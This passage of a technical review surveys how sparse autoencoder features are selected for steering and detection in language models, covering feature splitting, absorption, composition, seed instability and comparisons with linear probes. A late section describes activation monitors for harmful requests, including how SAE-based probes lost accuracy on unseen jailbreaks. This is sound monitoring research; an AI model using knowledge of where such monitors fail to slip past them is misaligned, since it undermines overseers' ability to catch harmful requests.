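A more basic problem is that each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so dropping the feature also drops the concept. The mean of 0.546 covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, while prompting's 1.075 covers all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts were left. If it was 100, the other 400 would have to average about 0.23 for the mean over all 500 to be 0.293. Filtering doesn't improve those scores, so someone who needs one of those 400 concepts has to find another feature or use another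 method.

To make the comparison even, one could score prompting on only the surviving concepts, or keep all 500 concepts and search the dictionary for a better feature whenever the original fails. Prompting might score above 1.075 on the surviving concepts, because the output score favours concepts with their own vocabulary, which are probably easy to ask for in a prompt. The current result shows that one can use the output score to identify features that won't steer, but it doesn't show that a dictionary has a good steering feature for most concepts.

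### Choosing the concept to fit the feature

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, did run prompting on the same concepts as their features. They replaced the Neuronpedia labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature flags a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored how well each feature's flags matched each tag, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

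With these pairs, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the published LoRA score on several forums. Prompting also scored higher than it had with Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the model interpreted simple tags such as "baseball" more accurately. This supports the suspicion that a selected set of concepts can be easier for every method. Prompting still beat SAE steering overall, but steering nearly matched it on the concept score alone. The features did bring the topic into the text, and most of their remaining disadvantage came from lower scores for fluency and following the instruction.

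Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups, features chosen by how they fired also steered better than random ones. Firing patterns therefore carry some information about steering, which seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing the best detector didn't help.

The difference probably arises because Wu and colleagues fixed the concept and took the best feature for it, however poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of features and tags and could skip topics that the dictionary represented badly. Their rule also required a feature to fire on a large enough share of a post, which favours features for a whole topic over features for one trigger word. Choosing concepts this way can help a researcher show that some features steer the output, but it isn't an option for a user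 whose task is fixed.

### Ablation and attribution

The most direct way to select features for control is to change each one and measure what happens. Ablation sets a feature to zero on a prompt where it fires, and the selection score is the resulting change in the output. Attribution, which Templeton and colleagues used to compare two possible next tokens, estimates the same change from a gradient. Guo and colleagues give a more general form:

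αᵢ = E[ Δᵢ(h) · ∇F(h) ]

F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and E is the average over prompts. Δᵢ is the edit, which is −fᵢ(h)dᵢ for ablation and a fixed multiple of dᵢ for steering.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses causal effects to find the network of features behind a behaviour. In its SHIFT method, a person reviews the features that contribute to a classifier's decisions and ablates those irrelevant to the task, such as gender features in a classifier of professions. This improved how well the classifier generalised. SHIFT reverses the order of a label search, because the person reads only features that already have a measured or estimated effect.

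Guo and colleagues compared attribution with predictions based on natural text, using four models and tasks with short answers, such as naming a capital or an antonym. When removing a feature changed the output, attribution predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token of the prompt, and many of the selected features never fired there but still affected the answer from earlier tokens.

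In 28 comparisons of methods for picking the best steering feature from a shortlist, attribution ranked the feature with the largest effect first 16 times. The statistical method that had produced the shortlist did so three times, and ranking by the size of the probe's weights did so once. For every model and task, removing sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution changed the output on new prompts more than removing sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

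Attribution estimates are accurate for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at a feature's maximum activation, the estimates still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, they were wrong by more than half for most features. Steering often uses such high strengths, so attribution is better for shortlisting features than for predicting their effect.

How strongly a feature fires does predict one thing. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a 2026 paper on the structure of model outputs, reports 303 ablations in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between the feature's activation and the total change in the model's next-token probabilities was 0.896. A formula that also accounts for the model's sensitivity did even better, at 0.997:

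predicted change = ½ Δhᵀ G Δh

Δh is the edit, and the matrix G describes how much a small step in each direction changes the next-token probabilities. Neither measures whether the change affects the user's task. Attribution correlated at 0.987 with the size of the effect on a specific objective, compared with 0.525 for a score based on Δh and G. Removing a feature that fires strongly is a large edit, so it usually changes the output, but the change may be unrelated to the concept.

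### Effects that depend on the prompt or the dictionary

Features for single words should be the easiest case, since there is no doubt about what they represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified such features by looking for decoder directions close to one token's embedding, then removed them in seven combinations of model and dictionary. This significantly lowered the logit of each feature's own token in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

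Removing a feature often had little effect on the logit. Across six models, the average change was 0.52 logits for numbers but only 0.06 for common nouns, and just 13% of the common-noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The effect also depended on the dictionary. With Llama Scope, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, which suggests that the rest of the model compensated for the missing feature. Gemma Scope features were harder to compensate for. A user who switches dictionaries should therefore repeat the causal test, even if the new feature seems to match the old one.

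The effects of other features change between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in all the logits. If a feature works like a simple control, these changes should point in roughly the same direction each time.

In the three dictionaries tested at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 25 of the 10,632 features that help the model link cities to countries had effects with one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of the features in each dictionary had effects with a simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. More than half had no clear classification, so the study doesn't show what their effects look like.

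Features for operations such as copying a word were even less consistent, with three out of 239 having a single direction. Yet they mattered in a test where the model had to find a label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can be essential for copying without promoting any fixed word, because copying "apple" and copying "car" use the same operation but need different outputs. Someone who tests such a feature on a single prompt could easily misunderstand what it does.

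### Predicting steerability without a full test

Testing every feature is slow, so several groups have looked for faster ways to identify features that can steer the model. The fastest use the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a way to predict both what a feature detects and how it changes the output, without any text. The method compares the feature's weights with the model's token embeddings to predict what it detects, and uses the tokens it promotes to predict its effect on the output. An intervention then tests each prediction.

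Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict how much strength a feature needs. They chose features that fired more on harmful requests than on neutral text and had some effect on the output. For each feature i, they defined the required strength as

αᵢ* = the smallest α at which the refusal rate rises by at least 10 percentage points

They compared the strength each feature needed to reach the threshold with the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions, where this similarity is high, tended to need less strength at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (rank correlation −0.55) and, more weakly, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (−0.29) and on Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2). The correlation was close to zero at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. On Qwen3-8B, crowded features were more likely to miss the threshold altogether,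 and among the features that reached it, crowding was unrelated to the strength needed.

The likely reason is that steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar ones. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of the other features. Crowding may therefore help only when the neighbours also serve the user's goal. Otherwise, the same effect would produce unwanted changes, which Khan and colleagues didn't measure. They also tested only refusal, and their keyword-based measure missed about 42% of refusals. Crowding can suggest which features to test first, but it barely predicts the exact strength.

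Morise selects features by predicting how steering would change the firing of the whole dictionary. The method starts with ordinary text and a set of target texts, and adds up the mutual information between each feature's firing and the type of text. This total, J, measures how different the two sets look to the SAE. Steering should reduce it. From the SAE's weights, Morise derives an approximation for the effect of adding decoder directions with weights z:

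J(z) ≈ J(0) + t · z + ½ zᵀQz

The vector t gives each feature's individual contribution, and the matrix Q gives the interactions between features. For a single feature with values t and q, where q is positive, the best weight is −t/q and J falls by t²/(2q). At each step, the method adds the feature that most reduces J given those already selected, so a near-duplicate of a selected feature would reduce J only slightly. To protect fluency, the method excludes any feature that would move the firing pattern too far from that of general text.

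Morise tested this on seven kinds of discussion question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Steering Gemma 2 9B with 100 Gemma Scope features at a time produced the intended kind more often than prompting did for five of the seven, with almost no loss of fluency. This result against prompting is better than any in AxBench, but the conditions were more favourable. For the main experiment on Llama, Morise had 10,000 to 16,000 target texts for each kind of question. The comparison also used the best steering strength for each kind. The calculation predicts only how the features would fire, so a user still has to check the generated text.

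### The cost of testing

Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds on one graphics processor to compute the output score of one feature. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features would take 27 hours, and scoring one of 262,144 would take 18 days. Attribution scales much better. With 200 prompts and 200 candidate features, ablation requires up to 40,000 separate runs, while attribution requires one gradient per prompt, or 200 in total. If the task has a measurable output, it therefore makes sense to use attribution first and then intervene only on the best candidates.

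Finding the right strength takes even longer, because the user has to generate and judge text at each setting. AxBench used 140 answers per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 per feature, and Khan and colleagues 800. The best strength also differs between features, and the user should choose it on separate prompts.

Steering a feature too strongly damages the text. Wu and colleagues found that answers became less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased, for every steering method they tested. At layer 20, Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of their results because the output had become repetitive, incoherent or extremely short. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a product than in research. A user who wants to change a model's writing style should therefore compare features at strengths that leave the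 text equally fluent. Otherwise, the feature that changes the text most may do so only because it damages the text.

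## Concepts that no single feature captures

The selection methods described so far are all meant to find features that match a concept, but a dictionary may have no single feature that does. The toy dictionary in the first section had no feature for French text, only one that fired on French token A and another that fired on French token C. Researchers have found three ways this happens in real dictionaries. One concept can be divided among several features (splitting), a general feature can fail to fire where a more specific one fires (absorption), and one feature can combine several concepts (composition).

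### Splitting

In feature splitting, one feature of a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. In a wider dictionary, they found three base64 features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

A single dictionary can also split one concept across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show which letter a token starts with. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L".

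Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by training a classifier on the best k features, then on the best k + 1. If the extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. Suppose a test set has 700 tokens starting with "l" and 300 starting with "L", and a separate feature detects each group perfectly. The lowercase feature alone has an F1 of 2 × 700 / (2 × 700 + 300) = 0.82, and the two together have an F1 of 1. In the real cases they inspected, the increase was usually 0.05 to 0.1.

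If a concept is split between one feature for lowercase words and another for capitalised words, a user who keeps only the lowercase feature would miss every capitalised word, and removing that feature would leave the other half of the concept in place. The user could not detect the split from the labels, because each label describes its own feature correctly. Splitting also lowers selection scores. If a concept has ten equally common variants, each with its own feature, and each text contains one variant, none of the ten features can have a frequency difference above 0.1. A loosely related feature with a difference of 0.2 would outrank them all.

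### Absorption

Absorption affects hierarchical concepts, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. A dictionary could activate both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature on this word, but it can use fewer active features if the "short" feature also encodes the first letter and the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate.

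Suppose "starts with S" has direction s and "short" has direction t, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "short" is s + t, and the activation for other S words is s.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
| Other S words | Feature 1 fires at 1 | Feature 1 fires at 1 |
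| "short" | Features 1 and 2 fire at 1 | Feature 2 fires at 1.41 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. An encoder row of s − t for feature 1 is enough to produce this pattern, since it gives 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data to confirm this. When four underlying features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorption pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two.

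The researchers found the same pattern at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary detects tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its cosine similarity with a linear probe for S is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction. On this token, removing feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the probe direction out of feature 1085, removing what remained of it had no significant effect.

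To measure how common this is, they computed

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

"A is for Absorption" counts a token as absorbed if a probe correctly identifies its first letter, none of the features for that letter activate, and one other feature, slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The paper found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several features absorb the letter together.

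Choosing a different L0 helps only partly. At a low L0, the first-letter features were accurate when they fired but missed many tokens. Raising L0 reduced the misses but added false positives. The best results came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but even in these ranges no dictionary matched the linear probe.

Absorption is hard to notice because a dashboard shows only the texts on which a feature fires. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for insults, but one slur has its own feature and the general one does not fire on it. The general feature's examples would all be insults, so its label would look right. If the slur appears in 2% of toxic texts, its feature has a frequency difference of at most 0.02, which is too low for most shortlists. A filter built from the shortlist would miss texts in which this slur is the only insult.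 Repeating the selection on only the toxic texts that the filter missed can find the missing feature.

The effect of steering depends on whether the user adds a feature or removes it. In the worked example, feature 1 still has the decoder direction s, so adding it promotes words that start with S. But setting it to zero has no effect on "short", where it is already zero.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite case, in which specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one "fruit" feature. Suppose k of these concepts are present at once, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost kλ, while a shared one costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

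λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, someone looking for apples would find only a feature for fruit.

### Composition

In composition, a single feature represents a combination of concepts that can occur independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A wider dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. The wider dictionary is sparser but has no single feature for "blue".

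A user who wants to detect blue objects would then need three features. Steering with "blue square" to get more blue would also add squares. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of equal length, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "blue".

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. "Albert Einstein" is an accurate label for the original feature, but steering with that feature might also produce more text about Germany.

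The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is incomplete. But the parts were informative enough that GPT-4o-mini, given only their descriptions, picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

*Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by finding each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging the results. A high average suggests that several features carry the same information, although splitting could also cause this.

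### Different runs find different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a 32K dictionary on Pythia-160M, and 30% for a 131K dictionary on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

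Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Someone working on legal text could find this feature in one dictionary and nothing similar in another trained on the same data.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run, which averaged about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depended on the activation rule.

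| Activation rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The unstable features had little effect on the model. Removing stable features increased loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features also described word fragments more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of labels for stable features.

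Different runs also tended to place their unstable features in the same region of the activation space, even when the individual directions differed. This seems similar to describing the same plane with different pairs of axes. Both dictionaries often contain the information, but no single feature in one corresponds to a feature in the other. This should matter less to someone who uses a group of features than to someone who relies on one.

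Checking whether a feature reappears in other SAEs can also reveal problems that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost all the stable features disappeared, although some labels still scored well. Most users can't train extra SAEs, but they can look for a similar decoder direction in another public dictionary for the same layer and site. A match within Gemma Scope is weaker evidence, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for the whole collection.

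### Wider dictionaries add and rearrange features

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths by moving features from one to another, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature from a wider dictionary reduces the narrow dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature contains information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

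For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features were new compared with a dictionary half as wide. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the narrower dictionary had no close match. The other features mostly covered information that the narrower dictionary already had, but some resembled several of its features at once, as one would expect if they combined those features. A wider dictionary may therefore contain a feature that a narrower one lacks, but it may also lose a general feature that the narrower one had. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for each task.

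Features may be more stable than this suggests if the dictionaries are large enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, wider dictionaries recover more of these basic features, starting with the most common. In their experiments, about 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in each of five wider dictionaries.

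They also predict that general features which disappear as a dictionary gets wider should eventually return. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets. It learns a general pet feature. With room for two, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can have separate features for pets, dogs and cats. The table shows how often the best feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

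| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the narrower dictionaries use as many active features as the widest one, so their low L0 was probably the main cause. They tested only embedding models, so the results may not apply to the residual streams that most public dictionaries cover.

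In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can't contain a feature that fires only when another feature is also firing. For example, it can't have both "dog" and "labrador" unless "dog" doesn't fire on labradors. In this account, absorption is a kind of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "a dog of some other breed". Splitting also doesn't have to stop as the dictionary gets wider, because with enough features, giving every data point its own feature is an optimal solution.

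The two theories differ mainly in how they treat sparsity. Dorrell assumes a penalty on every activation, so combining two features that occur together always reduces the total penalty. Peng and colleagues set a maximum number of active features, and below that maximum, combining features has no benefit. This suggests that TopK dictionaries could avoid absorption if k were high enough. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK dictionaries, but k may have been too low. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues increased k from 32 to 80, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%.

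Hierarchies can also change with the text. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features from a GPT-2 dictionary and found no forbidden pairs on text like the training data, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loanwords fired so widely that it was active whenever a feature for words like "as" was active. A user should therefore check how features overlap on texts from their own task.

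### Training methods that reduce the problem

Matryoshka training, the method used for Gemma Scope 2, discourages absorption because the first part of the dictionary also has to reconstruct activations without the later parts. If "starts with S" is in the first part and "short" is in a later one, the general feature still has to fire on "short" because the first part can't use the specific feature. In a toy experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE avoided it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method also substantially reduced splitting and composition on Gemma 2 2B, but that it doesn't guarantee that different runs find the same features.

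Other methods change the training data or the loss. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a way to disrupt patterns of words that occur together, which reduced absorption on two models. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty to make the SAE choose features more consistently across examples. These methods require training a new SAE, so they don't help someone who has already chosen a published dictionary.

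### Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection

Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), from Liu and colleagues, works with existing dictionaries and is meant to recover split features that a selection score has ranked too low. The random mixtures that steered better than the top 100 suggested that such features exist, and so did a comparison with linear probes trained on the same examples. The similarity between a feature's direction and the probe's fell quickly with rank, but several low-ranked features were still close to the probe direction.

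To select k features, NIFS uses four steps.

1. Rank the features with any existing selection score and keep the top 2k as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature, and add the β features in the pool whose directions are most similar to it.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way until there are k features in total.
4. Reduce the steering strength of each added neighbour according to its similarity to the core features.

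For neighbour i with average activation z̄ᵢ, the new strength is

z̄ᵢ′ = z̄ᵢ × (highest cosine similarity between dᵢ and any core feature's direction)

With k = 100 and β = 3, the method would choose 25 core features and 75 neighbours, if no two core features shared a neighbour. A neighbour with an average activation of 4 and a similarity of 0.3 would get a strength of 1.2.

Liu and colleagues added NIFS to the four selection scores they had compared earlier. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

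| Score | Llama 2 7B: conflict | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflict | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.1 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.0 |
| SAIF | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| STA | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| SpARE | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +4.2 |

The average gain was 1.4 points, and fluency hardly changed. Seventeen of the 24 gains were statistically significant, but only at the lenient level of p < 0.1. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 results improved, with changes from −0.2 to +2.8 points. NIFS therefore improves results fairly reliably, but usually only by a little. The choice of selection score often matters more. On sentiment with Llama, for example, SpARE without NIFS scored 18 points higher than STA with NIFS.

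Choosing similar features seems to matter. In a separate toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, NIFS beat by 2 to 6 points a version that replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool. But similar directions reinforce each other when added, so some of the gain could come from a stronger push in one direction, and the result doesn't prove that the neighbours are split parts of one concept.

The neighbours' labels also give only partial support. A core feature for frustration and anger had related neighbours, for profanity and strong negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. But a feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks with a similarity of 0.44. Some of these labels may be wrong, but NIFS can also add the neighbours of an irrelevant core feature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the original ranking.

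### How many features to select

For detection, a user can also use the test for splitting to decide when to stop adding features. They can add features one at a time and stop when the next one no longer improves F1 by a useful amount on separate examples. A feature that catches rare absorbed cases may raise F1 by less than this, so it's worth reading the missed examples before stopping.

The best number of features for steering varies widely. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a method that first removes features unrelated to the topic. On a dataset about survival instinct, the method worked poorly with about five features or fewer, beat steering with the difference between average activations from 13 features, worked best with 15 to 20, and then got worse. Liu and colleagues tried 100 to 1,500 features without removing unrelated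 ones. Success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. In their separate toxicity test, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the selection score.

Adding more features can make steering worse because lower-ranked ones add side effects without helping much. Suppose each of ten good features pushes the model by 1 in the intended direction and by 1 in an unrelated direction of its own. Together they push by 10 in the intended direction and by √10, or about 3.2, in unrelated ones, so the total push has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the intended direction. Adding 100 features that have only side effects of the same size leaves the intended push at 10 but raises the unrelated push to √110, or about 10.5. The similarity falls to 0.69, so at the same overall strength, steering produces less of the intended change and more side effects.

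A success rate can hide this damage. When Liu and colleagues used many features to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, the mean-difference score seemed to do extremely well, but only because the model had stopped producing meaningful text and its meaningless output counted as non-toxic. They went back to 100 features for their main comparison. Adding more features usually makes the total push larger, so a user should also adjust the steering strength when changing the number of features.

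## Selected features compared with directions trained for the task

Someone with enough labelled examples to select features could train a linear probe on them instead. The probe gives one direction for the whole concept, even if a dictionary splits that concept among many features. Every feature is also a linear score, apart from its activation rule, so with unlimited, representative examples the best probe should be about as accurate as the best feature or better. A ready-made feature can have a clear advantage only when the examples are few or misleading. A probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights, which can fit chance patterns in a small sample, while selecting a feature only means choosing from a fixed list.

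### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether this advantage exists (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, February 2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20.

The SAE probes were logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope features with the largest absolute difference in mean activation. The competing methods, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, used the model's activations directly.

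Kantamneni and colleagues tried several methods, kept the one with the best AUC on validation data, and then measured it on test data, as a practitioner would. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score. Choosing on validation data is fairer than picking the SAE probe that does best on the test data, which would reward luck.

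With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the highest validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the conditions harder.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
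| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after translation into French. The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't mention any limit to English. Dropping features whose labels looked irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

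The last token misses features that fire only earlier in the text, so on 60 of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens. The share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still read only the last token, so the researchers also trained an attention probe, which computes

score = Σ wₜ (hₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of hₜ · q over the tokens

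In an attention probe, the vector q determines which tokens count, and the vector v determines what counts as evidence. When the baselines included attention probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

The main positive result for SAE features on known concepts has the same weakness. In April 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reported that probes on pooled SAE features usually detected harassment, violence and factual errors better than linear probes on GPT-4o's activations. The linear probes used either the last token's activations or the maximum of each coordinate over the text. Taking the maximum makes little sense when individual coordinates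 have no meaning of their own. The study did not include an attention probe. When the test texts differed from the training texts in language or format, the SAE probes did worse than last-token probes in two of four comparisons.

However, pooling is unlikely to explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the positive and negative studies also used different features, classifiers and baselines. The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* wasn't compared with a trained probe, so its results can't resolve the disagreement.

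### Detecting harmful requests

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to real monitoring. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the Gemma 2 9B chat model, including prompts with jailbreaks. They had expected a few SAE features to generalise better than a probe, because a probe can use any small accidental difference between the classes.

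There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 prompts from other sources for testing generalisation. The training set included four jailbreaks, and the generalisation set had two others. Both sets also had prompts that contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as to count its words or repeat it in capitals.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data, which contained new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features did fit it, but they lost accuracy on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

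Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data. They can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from missing features and how much from the concept itself. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, even in a perfect dictionary.

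The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs in one respect, because the linear probe benefited from the correction of a problem that the SAE had exposed. An early selection included a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results and those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and partly because of the poor steering scores that Wu and colleagues had found in AxBench.

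### Newer dictionaries

Tests from 2026 haven't reversed these results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new type of SAE that beats older ones clearly on the SAEBench classification tasks but only marginally on the 113 tasks. On four standard text classification tasks, Delisle and Tan compared feature sets of different sizes with a probe on the full activation.

| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B accuracy | Gemma 2 9B accuracy |
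|---|---|---|
| 1 selected feature | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| 20 selected features | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| 100 selected features | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Full activation | 86.0% | 86.4% |

With 100 features, the loss is only two or three percentage points, so most of the information is in the dictionary but spread over many features, as expected from feature splitting. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found the same in a protein-structure model. For strands, one type of protein structure, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a linear probe. A probe on all the features recovered about 97% of the linear probes' F1 in the main part of the model.

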